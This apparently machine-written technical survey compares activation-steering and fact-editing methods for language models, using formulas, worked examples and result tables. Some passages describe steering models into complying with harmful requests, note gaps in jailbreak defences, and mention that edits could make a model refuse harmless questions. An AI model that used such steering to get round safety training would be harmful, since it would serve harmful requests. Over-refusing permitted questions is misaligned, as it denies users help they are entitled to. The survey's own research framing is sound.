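| Shortest step | (0.05, 0.05) | 0.071 | 0.126 |
| Cheapest step | (0.001, 0.099) | 0.099 | 0.005 |

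The step that minimizes KL divergence is 40% longer than the shortest step but causes about a twenty-fifth of the divergence. This is the largest possible reduction when sensitivities differ by a factor of 100, which follows from a formula that Wang and colleagues prove. The reduction depends on how q is spread across sensitive and insensitive directions. If q were (1, 0), the two steps would be the same.

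The formula can take very long steps along very insensitive directions. With G = diag(100, 0.000001) and q = (1, 0.001), it reaches p = 0.1 with a step of length 99. The predicted KL divergence is only 0.005, but a local approximation is unlikely to hold over that distance. Practical methods therefore use damping, which adds a positive constant to every diagonal entry of G. This turns the step back towards q but gives up some of the predicted reduction in KL divergence.

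The same calculation appears in optimisation. Natural gradient descent multiplies a gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information, just as the formula above multiplies q by G⁻¹, so that equal steps cause roughly equal changes in predictions. A trust region limits the size of a change so that a local approximation stays valid. Under the limit ½dᵀGd ≤ ε, the step that raises qᵀd the most again lies along G⁻¹q, and ε sets its length. Trust region policy optimisation, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, takes this kind of step, then measures the actual KL divergence and shortens the step if the divergence exceeds the limit.

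### FishBack

Wang and colleagues turned the formula into a steering method called FishBack. It takes 30 short steps, and before each one it computes q and G at the current activation and solves for a direction. The full calculation is feasible for GPT-2 Small. For the 8-billion-parameter models, the researchers kept only the 1,000 most likely tokens and the 50 most sensitive directions, and calculated J only once, at the starting point. Even with these simplifications, steering each prompt takes about as much computation as several hundred partial runs of the model, whereas contrastive activation addition just adds a stored vector.

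Wang and colleagues tested FishBack on three changes of verb form, such as "run" to "runs". The contexts came from web text, at positions where the model's three most likely next tokens were all on a list of verb forms and had a combined probability of at least 0.7. With each method, they steered the prediction until the new form had 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the probability on the listed verbs. They then measured off-target KL over the tokens not on the list, after rescaling those tokens' probabilities to sum to one. They compared methods at the same target share so that no method could get a lower off-target KL by steering less.

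The table shows the median ratio of each alternative's off-target KL to FishBack's, so figures above 1 favour FishBack. It covers four layers of GPT-2 Small and the early and middle layers of the larger models.

| Alternative | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive activation addition | 1.42 | 2.22 | 1.77 |
| Difference from a single prompt pair (ActAdd) | 6.52 | 3.50 | 2.93 |
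| Directions from attention-head probes (ITI) | 2.01 | 3.08 | 3.61 |
| FishBack without G | 1.30 | 1.79 | 2.45 |
| Best existing method in each case | 1.25 | 1.64 | 1.49 |

Across the five existing methods compared, the medians ranged from 1.4 to 6.5 on GPT-2 Small and from 1.8 to 3.6 on the larger models. Individual cases varied widely around these medians. On GPT-2 Small, for example, contrastive activation addition had the lower off-target KL in 31% of cases.

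The row "FishBack without G" is the most informative about the theory. This Euclidean version runs the same procedure but moves straight along q, so the difference between the two versions comes from G's correction. The comparison covers only cases where both versions reached the target. On Qwen3-8B, the Euclidean version reached 23% to 36% of targets, depending on the layer, so the figure of 2.45 describes a minority of cases.

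The formula's direction can make very slow progress along q, so Wang and colleagues fix the cosine between FishBack's step and q at 0.3 for GPT-2 Small and 0.5 for the larger models. They use the formula only to choose the part of the step at right angles to q. The resulting step doesn't exactly minimize the predicted KL divergence. In the two-coordinate example, the minimizing step has a cosine of 0.71 with q. Reducing the cosine to 0.5 gives the step (−0.037, 0.137), which has a predicted KL divergence of 0.076. This is 15 times the minimum but still below the shortest step's 0.126.

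The advantage disappeared about three quarters of the way through the larger models. Only 1 of 18 comparisons on Llama-3-8B and 2 of 18 on Qwen3-8B were statistically significant there, compared with 15 of 17 and 15 of 18 at the early layers. Wang and colleagues attribute this to G becoming more even, which leaves less to correct. Their explanation fits Qwen3-8B, where the ratio between the largest and smallest measured sensitivities fell from 18,000 at the middle layer to 2,900, but not Llama-3-8B, where the ratio only fell from 4,000 to 3,900 while the number of significant comparisons dropped from ten to one.

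The fixed cosine may be part of the reason. At these late layers, the direction given by the formula had a median cosine with q of 0.82 in Llama-3-8B and 0.87 in Qwen3-8B. Fixing the cosine at 0.5 makes the sideways correction roughly two and a half to three times the size given by the formula, and under the quadratic approximation, a correction more than twice that size is worse than none. But the correction was also about twice the formula's size at Qwen3-8B's middle layer, where FishBack did well, so this can't be the whole explanation.

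As a measure of damage, off-target KL also misses shifts in probability between listed tokens, such as from "run" to "walk" when both are on the list. Wang and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that listed tokens hold a small share of the probability, but they selected contexts in which those tokens hold at least 70%. They also examined only single next-token predictions. Their results are good evidence that G reduces disturbance to unrelated tokens in early and middle layers, but they don't show whether steered models write better text or keep more of their abilities.

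Because calculating J takes a lot of computation, Oozeer and colleagues trained a small network to approximate the distance that G defines. The network maps activations of Llama-3.1-8B to points whose separation matches the Hellinger distance between the model's predictions, which is proportional to the ordinary distance between the square roots of the probabilities. For small changes, KL divergence is about four times the squared Hellinger distance, so minimizing either one gives the same direction for the edit.

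They steered the model from one answer to another in arithmetic on weekdays, months, letters and ages, and measured how close the intermediate predictions stayed to ones the model produces naturally. Their method did 12 times better than the best alternative on weekdays and 2.4 times better on months, but it did worse than the best alternative on letters and ages, which have many more possible answers. They were looking for a natural path to a new answer, so these results don't directly measure side effects on other inputs.

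### CANS

FishBack recalculates its edit for every prompt. *CANS* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates one edit in advance and limits its average effect on a sample of ordinary text. It multiplies the output of each MLP neuron j by a coefficient 1 + eⱼ. Scaling a neuron's output has the same effect as rescaling one column of the MLP's second matrix, so a developer can apply the edit directly to the weights.

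To find which neurons help, Wu and colleagues mark short target phrases in the model's own responses. These include refusal phrases such as "not ethical", which they want to make more likely, and toxic phrases, which they want to make less likely. The gradient gⱼ is the rate at which the log-probability of these phrases moves in the desired direction as neuron j's coefficient increases.

The researchers compute the penalty from Wikipedia passages in the WikiText-2 dataset. The unedited model writes four continuations of each passage, up to 64 tokens long. For each continuation, the researchers calculate the gradient s of its total log-probability with respect to all the coefficients. The Fisher information F is the average of ssᵀ. If an edit changes the coefficients by e, then ½eᵀFe approximates the KL divergence between the original and edited models over whole continuations.

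A matrix covering every pair of neurons would be too large to store, so CANS keeps only the diagonal entries Fⱼ, the average of sⱼ² for each neuron. With a damping constant λ and a budget ε, the problem is to

maximise Σ gⱼeⱼ, subject to ½ Σ (Fⱼ + λ)eⱼ² ≤ ε.

Its solution is

eⱼ = √( 2ε / Σ gₖ²/(Fₖ + λ) ) · gⱼ/(Fⱼ + λ).

If two neurons help the target equally but changing one affects the model's predictions four times as much, that neuron is changed a quarter as much as the other. Every neuron can be changed, and the budget sets the overall strength of the edit. In the safety test on Qwen3-4B, the largest budget was 1.67, or about 0.026 per token of a 64-token continuation. Raising the budget from 0.021 to 1.67 cut the share of harmful requests that the model fulfilled from 10.00% to 1.75%, and lowered its average benchmark score by 0.68 points.

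The formula can still produce extreme coefficients. In the toxicity edit on Qwen3-4B, one differed from 1 by 42. Wu and colleagues therefore clip coefficients to between 0.25 and 1.75 in the safety and toxicity tests, which affects at most 0.352% of neurons. They don't clip them in the hallucination tests. Clipping can't increase the estimated change in the model's predictions, but the clipped edit is no longer the best one for the amount of change allowed, because it leaves part of that amount unused.

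The table compares CANS with a baseline that ranks neurons by gⱼ alone and rescales the top few thousand equally. Each figure comes from the setting that most reduced the unwanted behaviour. Capability is the average score on IFEval (following instructions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) and MMLU. Changes in capability are in percentage points.

| Test and model | Unwanted behaviour: before | CANS | Gradient only | Capability change: CANS | Gradient only |
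|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, Llama-3-8B | 14.00% | 1.00% | 1.25% | −3.56 | −8.56 |
| Safety, Qwen3-4B | 15.50% | 1.75% | 1.50% | −1.11 | −2.93 |
| Toxicity, Llama-2-7B | 37.33% | 16.50% | 17.00% | +1.41 | −0.33 |
| Toxicity, Qwen3-4B | 19.17% | 1.00% | 4.33% | +0.48 | −1.71 |
| Hallucination, Llama-3.1-8B | 17.75% | 0.75% | 3.25% | −0.06 | −4.30 |
| Hallucination, Qwen3-4B | 32.50% | 29.75% | 30.00% | +0.11 | −0.40 |

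CANS lost less capability in all six tests while changing the behaviour about as much or more. The three benchmarks contain about 1,650 questions in total, so a one-point difference could be due to chance, but the losses on Llama-3-8B are too large for that. The 3.56-point loss on that model also means that limiting KL divergence didn't keep its abilities intact.

It is harder to tell how much of the advantage comes from the Fisher information, because the baseline not only ignores it but also changes far fewer neurons, all by the same factor. A fairer test would keep the CANS formula but penalize changes to every neuron equally, as FishBack's Euclidean version does for directions.

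The three benchmarks were not designed to measure two possible side effects. Making refusal phrases more likely could lead the model to refuse harmless requests. The responses that Wu and colleagues used to reduce hallucination included "I don't know", so the edit could also make the model decline questions it can answer.

### COAST

A cheaper substitute for G uses only statistics of the activations. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, begin with the features that an edit might disturb. If f is the direction of one such feature, moving the state from h to x changes its alignment with f by f·(x − h). Averaging the square of this change over all features gives

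cost = (x − h)ᵀC(x − h), where C is the average of ffᵀ.

No one has a complete list of a model's features, so the COAST method replaces C with the second-moment matrix, the average of hhᵀ over a sample of activations. It then looks for the state x with the lowest penalty under C among those that have the original length and a chosen cosine with the steering vector. The search starts from the result of spherical steering and improves it by gradient descent. When C penalizes every direction equally, spherical steering already gives the lowest penalty.

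For example, take the state (0, 0.6, 0.8), a steering vector along the first axis, a target cosine of 0.6 and C = diag(1, 25, 1). Spherical steering shrinks the second and third coordinates by the same factor and gives (0.6, 0.48, 0.64), a squared change of 0.75 when weighted by C. COAST barely changes the second coordinate, which C weights most heavily, and gives about (0.6, 0.59, 0.54), a weighted squared change of 0.43.

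COAST's penalty is almost the reverse of the Mahalanobis length in In-Distribution Steering. If activations average zero and have variances of 4 and 25 along two axes, unit steps along those axes have Mahalanobis lengths of 0.5 and 0.2, but COAST penalties of 4 and 25. Mahalanobis length measures how unusual the edited state is, while COAST's penalty measures how far the edit moves along directions in which activations are usually large. Neither accounts for the edit's effect on later layers. If moving along a high-variance direction had no effect on those layers, it would have a large penalty under COAST and none under G.

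Nguyen and colleagues tested whether their cost predicts lost ability by steering Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct at various strengths, with both COAST and plain vector addition. On each of six benchmarks with 100 questions, the correlation between average cost and accuracy was below −0.9. This supports the matrix C less than it appears to, because stronger steering both raises the cost and lowers accuracy. Almost any measure that grows with strength would therefore correlate strongly with accuracy, including the plain distance between x and h, and the researchers report no comparison with such measures.

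The direct comparison with spherical steering is a better test of the matrix, because the two methods differ only in C. The goal of steering here was to make four models comply with harmful requests, so a higher compliance rate means a stronger effect. The figures are averages over all steering strengths.

| Model | Compliance: spherical | COAST | Accuracy: spherical | COAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
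| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.67% | 52.13% | 65.95% | 65.70% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52.68% | 54.76% | 60.10% | 60.43% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.64% | 6.93% | 71.41% | 71.39% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.28% | 19.48% | 71.88% | 72.17% |

Average accuracy differs by at most 0.33 points, in either direction. Nguyen and colleagues also report accuracy up to 20 points higher than with plain addition at the same compliance rate. Since spherical steering performs nearly as well as COAST, most of that gain probably comes from controlling the length and angle of the state, and little from C. COAST slows the models only slightly, by 0.9% to 4.0%.

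### Where the approximations fail

The quadratic formula is accurate only for small changes, and it can be badly wrong when a model is confident, because small changes in the scores then barely affect the predictions even if a larger change would reverse them. In the earlier example of two tokens with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, an edit that shifts the gap between their scores by 5 in favour of the unlikely token raises that token's probability to 0.60. The formula predicts a KL divergence of 0.12, but the true value is 0.86.

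A formula that estimates the KL divergence inaccurately can still give a good direction for an edit. Wang and colleagues tested this on small synthetic models, where they could calculate which edit achieved the desired effect with the smallest KL divergence. Their steps were typically 82 to 1,183 times longer than the distance within which they could guarantee the formula's accuracy, but the median cosine between the formula's direction and the best one was at least 0.997. Such guarantees are very cautious, and a synthetic softmax model is far simpler than a transformer, but the result suggests that the formula is more dependable for comparing directions than for keeping the KL divergence below a set limit.

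CANS depends on the budget itself, and Wu and colleagues checked its accuracy by halving the outputs of 8,000 neurons at a time. The predicted KL divergence was mostly within 20% of the measured value. The KL divergence is harder to predict for the edits that CANS produces, because the formula makes its largest changes to neurons whose estimated effect on it is small, and some of those estimates are small only because of sampling error. CANS also lacks a safeguard used in trust region policy optimisation, which measures the actual KL divergence and shortens any step that exceeds the budget.

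Keeping only the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix ignores interactions between neurons. Suppose two neurons each have a diagonal entry of 1 and the entry linking them is 0.9. If both coefficients rise by 0.1, the diagonal approximation estimates the change in predictions as 0.01, while the full matrix gives 0.019 because the two changes reinforce each other. If one coefficient rises by 0.1 and the other falls by 0.1, the changes nearly cancel and the full matrix gives 0.001, but the diagonal estimate is still 0.01. The check on 8,000 neurons suggests that such effects largely average out in simple edits. They are more likely to matter when an edit changes many neurons that all contribute to the same behaviour.

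A budget also accounts only for the inputs used to calculate it. A neuron that responds only to computer code would have an Fⱼ near zero on Wikipedia text, so without damping, changing it would use almost none of the budget. Damping partly protects against this. Wu and colleagues set λ to the median of the Fⱼ, so changing a neuron with no measured effect still uses half as much of the budget as changing a typical neuron by the same amount. When they replaced the Wikipedia passages with prompts that ask a model to follow instructions, the trade-off between steering and capability was broadly similar. This suggests that the choice between these two general English datasets matters little, but it provides little evidence about specialised abilities that neither covers.

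### Training the model to tolerate steering

The methods so far take the model as fixed and look for a less disruptive edit. In *Steering Without Side Effects*, Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024) instead trained the model so that steering disturbs it less. They had found that a steering vector strong enough to improve safety could lower a model's MT-Bench score by about one point. MT-Bench rates answers to 80 open-ended questions on a ten-point scale.

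Their method, KL-then-steer, uses ordinary prompts that need no steering. At most training steps, it builds a random steering vector v from sentences about undesirable concepts such as crime and harmless ones such as tennis. It multiplies the vector by a random factor between −c and c, adds it to the model's activations and adjusts the weights to

minimise KL( steered model being trained ‖ original model without steering ),

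averaged over prompts and vectors. The remaining steps use no vector, so that the model also keeps its abilities when nobody steers it. Because this loss measures the KL divergence directly, it needs no quadratic approximation. It puts the steered model's distribution first, so it is lenient about tokens that the steered model has stopped producing.

In principle, this training could teach the model to ignore steering altogether, but Stickland and colleagues found that steering still worked on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. They attribute this to jailbreaks being different from the ordinary questions used in training. The protection therefore depends on the reference inputs' limited coverage, which is a weakness in CANS. Steering may have less effect on a harmful request that closely resembles an ordinary question.

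On Llama-2-7B-chat, their best method prevented 44% of successful jailbreaks and lowered the MT-Bench score by only 1.5%. It also worked for sycophancy, which the training hadn't targeted. When both models were steered against sycophancy with a vector of the same strength, the trained model chose a user's suggested answer less often than the original model did and gave more correct answers.

Stickland and colleagues intended the method for systems that steer only when a classifier flags a prompt as suspicious. Their classifier was a linear probe on the model's state at layer 20 of 32. Of the layers they tried, this was the earliest at which the probe correctly classified more than 60% of MT-Bench questions as safe. A probe that weak would often trigger steering on harmless prompts, and KL-then-steer reduces the harm when this happens. But KL-then-steer changes the model's weights, so it also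 affects prompts that the classifier doesn't flag, which conditional steering on an unmodified model does not. Stickland and colleagues report that preserving the unsteered model's performance was difficult and required choosing the training settings carefully.

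## Weight edits that try to leave other inputs unchanged

Changing a weight matrix W to W + D shifts its output by a different amount for each input. To correct a single fact, one can therefore look for a D that produces the required shift when the model processes text about that fact and almost no shift for other inputs. ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit choose D using statistics of the inputs that the matrix normally receives. Two methods from 2026, FisherEdit and CrispEdit, estimate how much changing the weights affects the model's predictions.

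### Keys and values

All five methods edit the second matrix of an MLP, W. ROME and its successors treat W as a store of facts, in which the input k is a key and the output v = Wk is the value stored under it. When the model processes "Space Needle", the key represents the subject, and the value carries information that later layers turn into the answer "Seattle". To change the answer to "Paris", these methods change W so that the same key produces a different value.

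In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. They added noise to the tokens of a subject's name, which lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points over 1,000 statements. Then they restored one internal state at a time to its original value and measured how much of the lost probability returned. Restoring the state at layer 15 on the last token of the name recovered 8.7 points. Restoring ten neighbouring MLP outputs on that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs.

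They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve the fact when the model reaches the end of the subject's name. This is still a hypothesis about where the model stores the fact. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* that an edit can work at a layer other than the one where the model stored the fact.

Meng and colleagues compute the new key k\* by averaging the MLP's key for the subject over 50 short random contexts. They use gradient descent to find the new value v\*, an output vector that makes the new answer likely. They also penalise KL divergence from the original model on prompts such as "Space Needle is a", so that the model still treats the subject as the same kind of thing.

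### ROME

ROME, short for rank-one model editing, writes the new value while disturbing the outputs for other keys as little as possible:

minimise E‖Dk‖², subject to (W + D)k\* = v\*.

The average E runs over typical keys, which Meng and colleagues collected from Wikipedia text. Let C be the average of kkᵀ over these keys, usually called the key covariance, and let r = v\* − Wk\* be the change that the edit has to write. Each row d of D then has to minimise dᵀCd while giving a fixed value of d·k\*. This is the same problem as finding the cheapest steering step, with C in place of the matrix G, and it has the same kind of solution:

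D = r (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*).

For any other key k, the output shifts by

Dk = r · (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*).

The fraction is the share of the written change that reaches k, and it equals 1 when k is k\*. Multiplying by C⁻¹ shrinks the part of k\* along directions in which ordinary keys are large, so the edit responds mainly to what is unusual about k\*.

If C = diag(100, 1) and the new key k\* is (1, 1), then C⁻¹k\* is (0.01, 1) and the denominator is 1.01. The edit changes the output for a common key such as (10, 0) by 0.1/1.01, or about 0.1, times the written change r. Choosing the smallest possible D without taking C into account gives r k\*ᵀ/(k\*·k\*), which changes the output for the same key by 5 times r.

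| Key | Smallest D | ROME |
|---|---|---|
| New key, (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Common key, (10, 0) | 5 | 0.10 |
| Rare key, (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| Mean square over typical keys | 25.25 | 0.99 |

ROME's matrix has about 1.4 times the length of the other, yet its mean squared disturbance is about 1/25 as large, because it disturbs the rare key more and the common keys less. The objective limits only the average disturbance across keys, so a key that shares the unusual features of k\* can receive almost the whole change, and some single edits make a model collapse.

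That sharing is useful when the other key belongs to a paraphrase of the same fact. Verma and colleagues measured the fraction in Llama-3.1-8B for keys that represent the same subject in two languages. For an English edit, it peaked at about 0.4 for German and stayed below 0.08 for Hindi and Urdu at every layer. The edit therefore barely affects Hindi and Urdu keys, including those it should change.

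Meng and colleagues tested ROME one edit at a time on CounterFact, a dataset of false statements they built for the test. The first two columns below give the percentage of prompts for which the model preferred the new answer to the true one. The last column gives the percentage for which it still preferred the true answer when asked about similar subjects that the edit should not affect. Later work calls the three scores efficacy, generalisation and specificity.

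| GPT-2 XL | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on each weight's change | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

A limit on how much each weight could change protected similar subjects, but the model then often failed to give the new answer when the question was reworded. ROME did better on both measures. In one test, the researchers edited GPT-2 XL to change Pierre Curie's field to medicine. After the ROME edit, the model still described Robert Millikan as an astronomer, whereas two other editing methods made it describe him as a medical scientist too.

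These scores miss some of the damage. Fifteen volunteers compared text from models edited with ROME to text from models edited with the limited form of fine-tuning. They more often judged ROME's text consistent with the new fact but tended to find it less fluent, even though the two methods had almost identical automatic fluency scores.

### MEMIT

ROME's equality constraint becomes a problem when an editor wants to insert thousands of facts at once, because satisfying every constraint exactly may require a very large D. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, replaced it with a penalty. Their method, MEMIT, balances errors on the new facts against disturbance to typical keys:

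minimise Σ ‖(W + D)kᵢ − vᵢ‖² + λ E‖Dk‖².

The sum runs over the new facts, and the second term is the preservation penalty. If K₁ is the matrix whose columns are the new keys and R contains the changes to be written, the solution is

D = RK₁ᵀ (λC + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹.

*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes ROME and MEMIT as two forms of one objective, which balances preserving old associations against memorising new ones. For a single new fact, MEMIT's update is ROME's update multiplied by s/(λ + s), where s = k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*. MEMIT's update therefore changes the outputs for other keys in the same proportions as ROME's, but the preservation penalty, weighted by λ, makes the changes smaller.

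Meng and colleagues typically set λ to 15,000, which is close to the average of s = kᵀC⁻¹k over typical keys in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. That average equals the number of dimensions, which is 16,384 for GPT-J's MLPs. For a new key with exactly that value of s, the edit would write about 52% of the change.

MEMIT makes up for such shortfalls by spreading each change over several layers (six in GPT-J), which it edits in order. Before editing each layer, it measures how much of the change is still missing at the last of these layers. It divides that amount by the number of layers left to edit, including the current one, and tries to write that share into the current layer.

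MEMIT reached 98.9% efficacy and 88.6% generalisation after 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J. Specificity, measured on answers about similar subjects, fell from 83.5% to 73.7%. Applying ROME 10,000 times in succession left all three scores at about 50%, which is chance level. Fine-tuning with a penalty on the size of the weights reached 99.4% efficacy but made the model's text extremely repetitive.

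### AlphaEdit's null-space projection

A penalty permits some disturbance whenever the gain on the new facts is large enough. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, proposed ruling it out altogether. They collect the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia as the columns of a matrix K₀. If P is a projection that sends all these keys to zero, so that PK₀ = 0, then replacing D with DP gives

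(W + DP)K₀ = WK₀.

The edited matrix would then return exactly the original value for every protected key, however large D was. On this basis, Fang and colleagues state that the projection guarantees unchanged outputs when a user asks about preserved knowledge. They can therefore drop MEMIT's preservation penalty and solve

minimise ‖(W + DP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖DP‖² + ‖DPK_p‖².

The first term fits the new values V₁. Fang and colleagues added the middle term, a penalty on the size of the edit, to make the calculation converge stably. The last term penalizes changes to the layer's output for the keys K_p of facts inserted in earlier edits.

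The guarantee requires an exact null space, a set of directions in which the protected keys have no component. *BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) notes that K₀K₀ᵀ usually has no zero eigenvalues, so no such direction exists. AlphaEdit instead treats every direction with an eigenvalue below 0.01 as part of the null space. The remaining disturbance, ‖DPK₀‖², can then be as large as 0.01 · ‖DP‖², and Liu and colleagues found that it accumulates over successive edits. Because this bound grows with the size of the edit, the stability term that Fang and colleagues added also helps to protect old knowledge.

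In the two-coordinate example, both eigenvalues of C are positive, so the exact null space contains only the zero vector and would permit no edit. Treating eigenvalues below 2 as zero would allow an edit along the second direction. The projected edit would then not disturb the common key (10, 0), which ROME disturbs by 0.1, and the rare key (0, 1) would receive the full change. AlphaEdit thus keeps or removes each direction entirely, while ROME adjusts them gradually through C⁻¹.

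Fang and colleagues inserted 2,000 CounterFact facts in batches of 100. The table gives their percentages for two of the three models they tested.

| Model and method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, unedited | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 |
| GPT-J, unedited | 16.2 | 18.6 | 83.1 |
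| GPT-J, MEMIT | 98.6 | 95.5 | 63.6 |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99.8 | 96.4 | 75.5 |

AlphaEdit clearly outperformed MEMIT, but specificity on Llama 3 still fell by more than 21 points. Its guarantee covers only 100,000 sampled keys, not every related subject, and is approximate even for those keys. AlphaEdit also uses a different size penalty from MEMIT, so the comparison doesn't establish whether the projection caused the improvement.

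Fang and colleagues report that adding the projection to MEMIT and two other methods improved editing scores by an average of 28% and the edited models' general abilities by 43%. They also report that Llama 3 kept its original performance on six language tests after AlphaEdit had inserted 3,000 facts.

### What the projection contributes

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *FisherEdit*, examined the components of AlphaEdit to see which one protects the model. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, only a few dozen of more than 14,000 directions exceeded the eigenvalue threshold. The projection matrix was therefore almost the identity and left most possible edits nearly unchanged.

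This alone doesn't prove that the projection is unimportant, because removing a single dominant direction in the two-coordinate example lowers the disturbance to the common key from 5 to 0. Yang and colleagues tested the projection more directly by switching it off, and efficacy, generalisation and specificity barely changed over most of the range of penalty strengths. This may be because the keys of new facts have only small components along the few directions that the projection removes.

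The size penalty had a much larger effect. When the researchers kept the projection but set the penalty strength to 0.00001, the updates grew by many orders of magnitude as editing continued and performance collapsed. At 0.0001 the updates spiked occasionally, and from 0.001 upwards they stayed bounded. The exact strength mattered little between 0.001 and 1, where the average of the three scores varied by 0.81 points on Llama and 1.56 on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

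Yang and colleagues also strengthened the projection by lowering the eigenvalue threshold. This improved specificity but sharply reduced efficacy and generalisation. Part of what distinguishes the new key lies in the directions that ordinary keys occupy, so removing those directions also removes information the edit depends on.

However, other results from the same work suggest that the projection does contribute something. The figures below come from 1,000 sequential edits on Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

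| Method | Penalty strength | Generalisation | Specificity | Average of three scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit, published setting | 1 | 90.15 | 73.25 | 87.73 |
| AlphaEdit, weaker penalty | 0.001 | 90.77 | 74.95 | 88.54 |
| Size penalty, no projection | 0.001 | 91.02 | 72.22 | 87.71 |
| FisherEdit | 0.001 | 90.92 | 75.68 | 88.83 |

The plain size penalty almost exactly matches the average score of AlphaEdit's published setting, which supports the view that the penalty accounts for most of AlphaEdit's performance. But at equal penalty strength, the version with the projection has 2.7 points higher specificity. When Yang and colleagues repeated AlphaEdit's published setting with three random seeds, specificity had a standard deviation of only 0.3 points, so the difference is unlikely to be chance. The projection seems to add a modest benefit to a penalty that prevents collapse, much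 less than would be expected from the guarantee. The test without the projection covered only the edited facts and their neighbours, so it doesn't show how much the projection protects abilities such as programming.

### FisherEdit

FisherEdit replaces the plain size penalty, which treats all weights alike, with one that charges more for changes to sensitive weights:

minimise ‖DK₁ − R‖² + ‖DK_p‖² + λ Σ Fᵢⱼ Dᵢⱼ².

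Here, Fᵢⱼ is the diagonal entry of the Fisher information for the weight in row i and column j. Yang and colleagues estimate it once, before editing, as the average squared gradient of the model's loss over 1,000 MMLU questions. As in CANS, no direction is completely ruled out, but a weight with four times the Fisher entry of an equally useful one changes a quarter as much.

ROME's covariance C measures how often and how strongly ordinary inputs use each column of W, so it treats all rows the same way. A weight's Fisher entry also depends on how sensitive the rest of the network is to its row's output. However, FisherEdit keeps only the diagonal, as CANS does, whereas C also records which inputs occur together.

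FisherEdit's advantage over AlphaEdit is consistent but mostly small. With three random orderings of the edits on Llama, FisherEdit scored 92.7% on generalisation and AlphaEdit scored 90.2%, while specificity was practically the same (73.9% against 73.8%). When AlphaEdit used the best of four penalty strengths for each model, FisherEdit's average score was still higher, by 0.29 points on Llama, 1.89 on Qwen and 0.98 on Olmo-3-7B-Instruct.

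Yang and colleagues also replaced the largest 1% of Fisher entries with the median value for their layer, which reduced specificity by 1.65 points, nearly half of FisherEdit's lead over the plain size penalty. Replacing all the entries with random numbers reduced efficacy, generalisation and specificity, so the benefit comes from estimating which weights are sensitive, not merely from treating weights unequally.

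After 1,000 edits with FisherEdit, the model's scores on six general benchmarks were stable, while AlphaEdit caused noticeable drops on HumanEval, a programming test, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The HumanEval result is more convincing because GPQA resembles MMLU, whose questions FisherEdit uses to estimate sensitivity. Both consist of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, so good performance on GPQA is weaker evidence about abilities that the estimate didn't cover.

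FisherEdit also needs far less preparation time than AlphaEdit. Yang and colleagues estimated the Fisher entries in 17.7 minutes, while computing AlphaEdit's projections took 10.8 hours. Each batch of 100 edits then took about 9% longer with FisherEdit.

### CrispEdit

Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026), in *CrispEdit*, start from the constraint that developers care about, which is that the model's performance on a reference dataset should stay the same. They want to

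minimise the loss on the edits, subject to distance from the original model on reference data ≤ ε.

Ikram and colleagues measure an edit's distance from the original model by taking the change in loss on the reference data and subtracting its linear part, which leaves a Bregman divergence. They subtract the linear part because, unless training has minimized that loss, it has a slope at the starting point that an edit could exploit. For a language model's usual loss, the negative log-probability of the correct token, this divergence is exactly the KL divergence between the original and edited predictions. The correct token cancels out because it affects only the linear part.

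For small edits, the constraint is therefore a quadratic function of the weight changes, whose matrix is the Fisher information. The matrix's eigenvalues, or curvatures, measure how quickly predictions change in each direction of weight space. During fine-tuning, CrispEdit removes the part of each gradient step that lies in directions with curvature above a threshold, so the weights move only in directions that barely affect predictions on the reference data.

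Storing the full curvature matrix for a large layer would be impossible, so CrispEdit approximates it using two much smaller matrices, a method known as Kronecker-factored approximate curvature. One is the covariance of the layer's inputs, the same matrix as ROME's C. The other, S, is the covariance of the gradients at the layer's output, which measures how sensitive the predictions are to each output direction. The curvature for a given pair of input and output directions is the product of their two eigenvalues. For example, if the input covariance has eigenvalues of 100 and 1, and S has eigenvalues of 1 and 0.001, the four pairs have curvatures of 100, 0.1, 1 and 0.001.

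| | Sensitive output (1) | Insensitive output (0.001) |
|---|---|---|
| Common input (100) | 100 | 0.1 |
| Rare input (1) | 1 | 0.001 |

AlphaEdit uses only the inputs to decide which edits to allow, so a threshold between 1 and 100 would allow everything in the bottom row and nothing in the top row. CrispEdit, with a curvature threshold of 0.5, would allow everything in the right-hand column. CrispEdit therefore lets an edit respond to very common inputs if it writes in an output direction that hardly affects the predictions.

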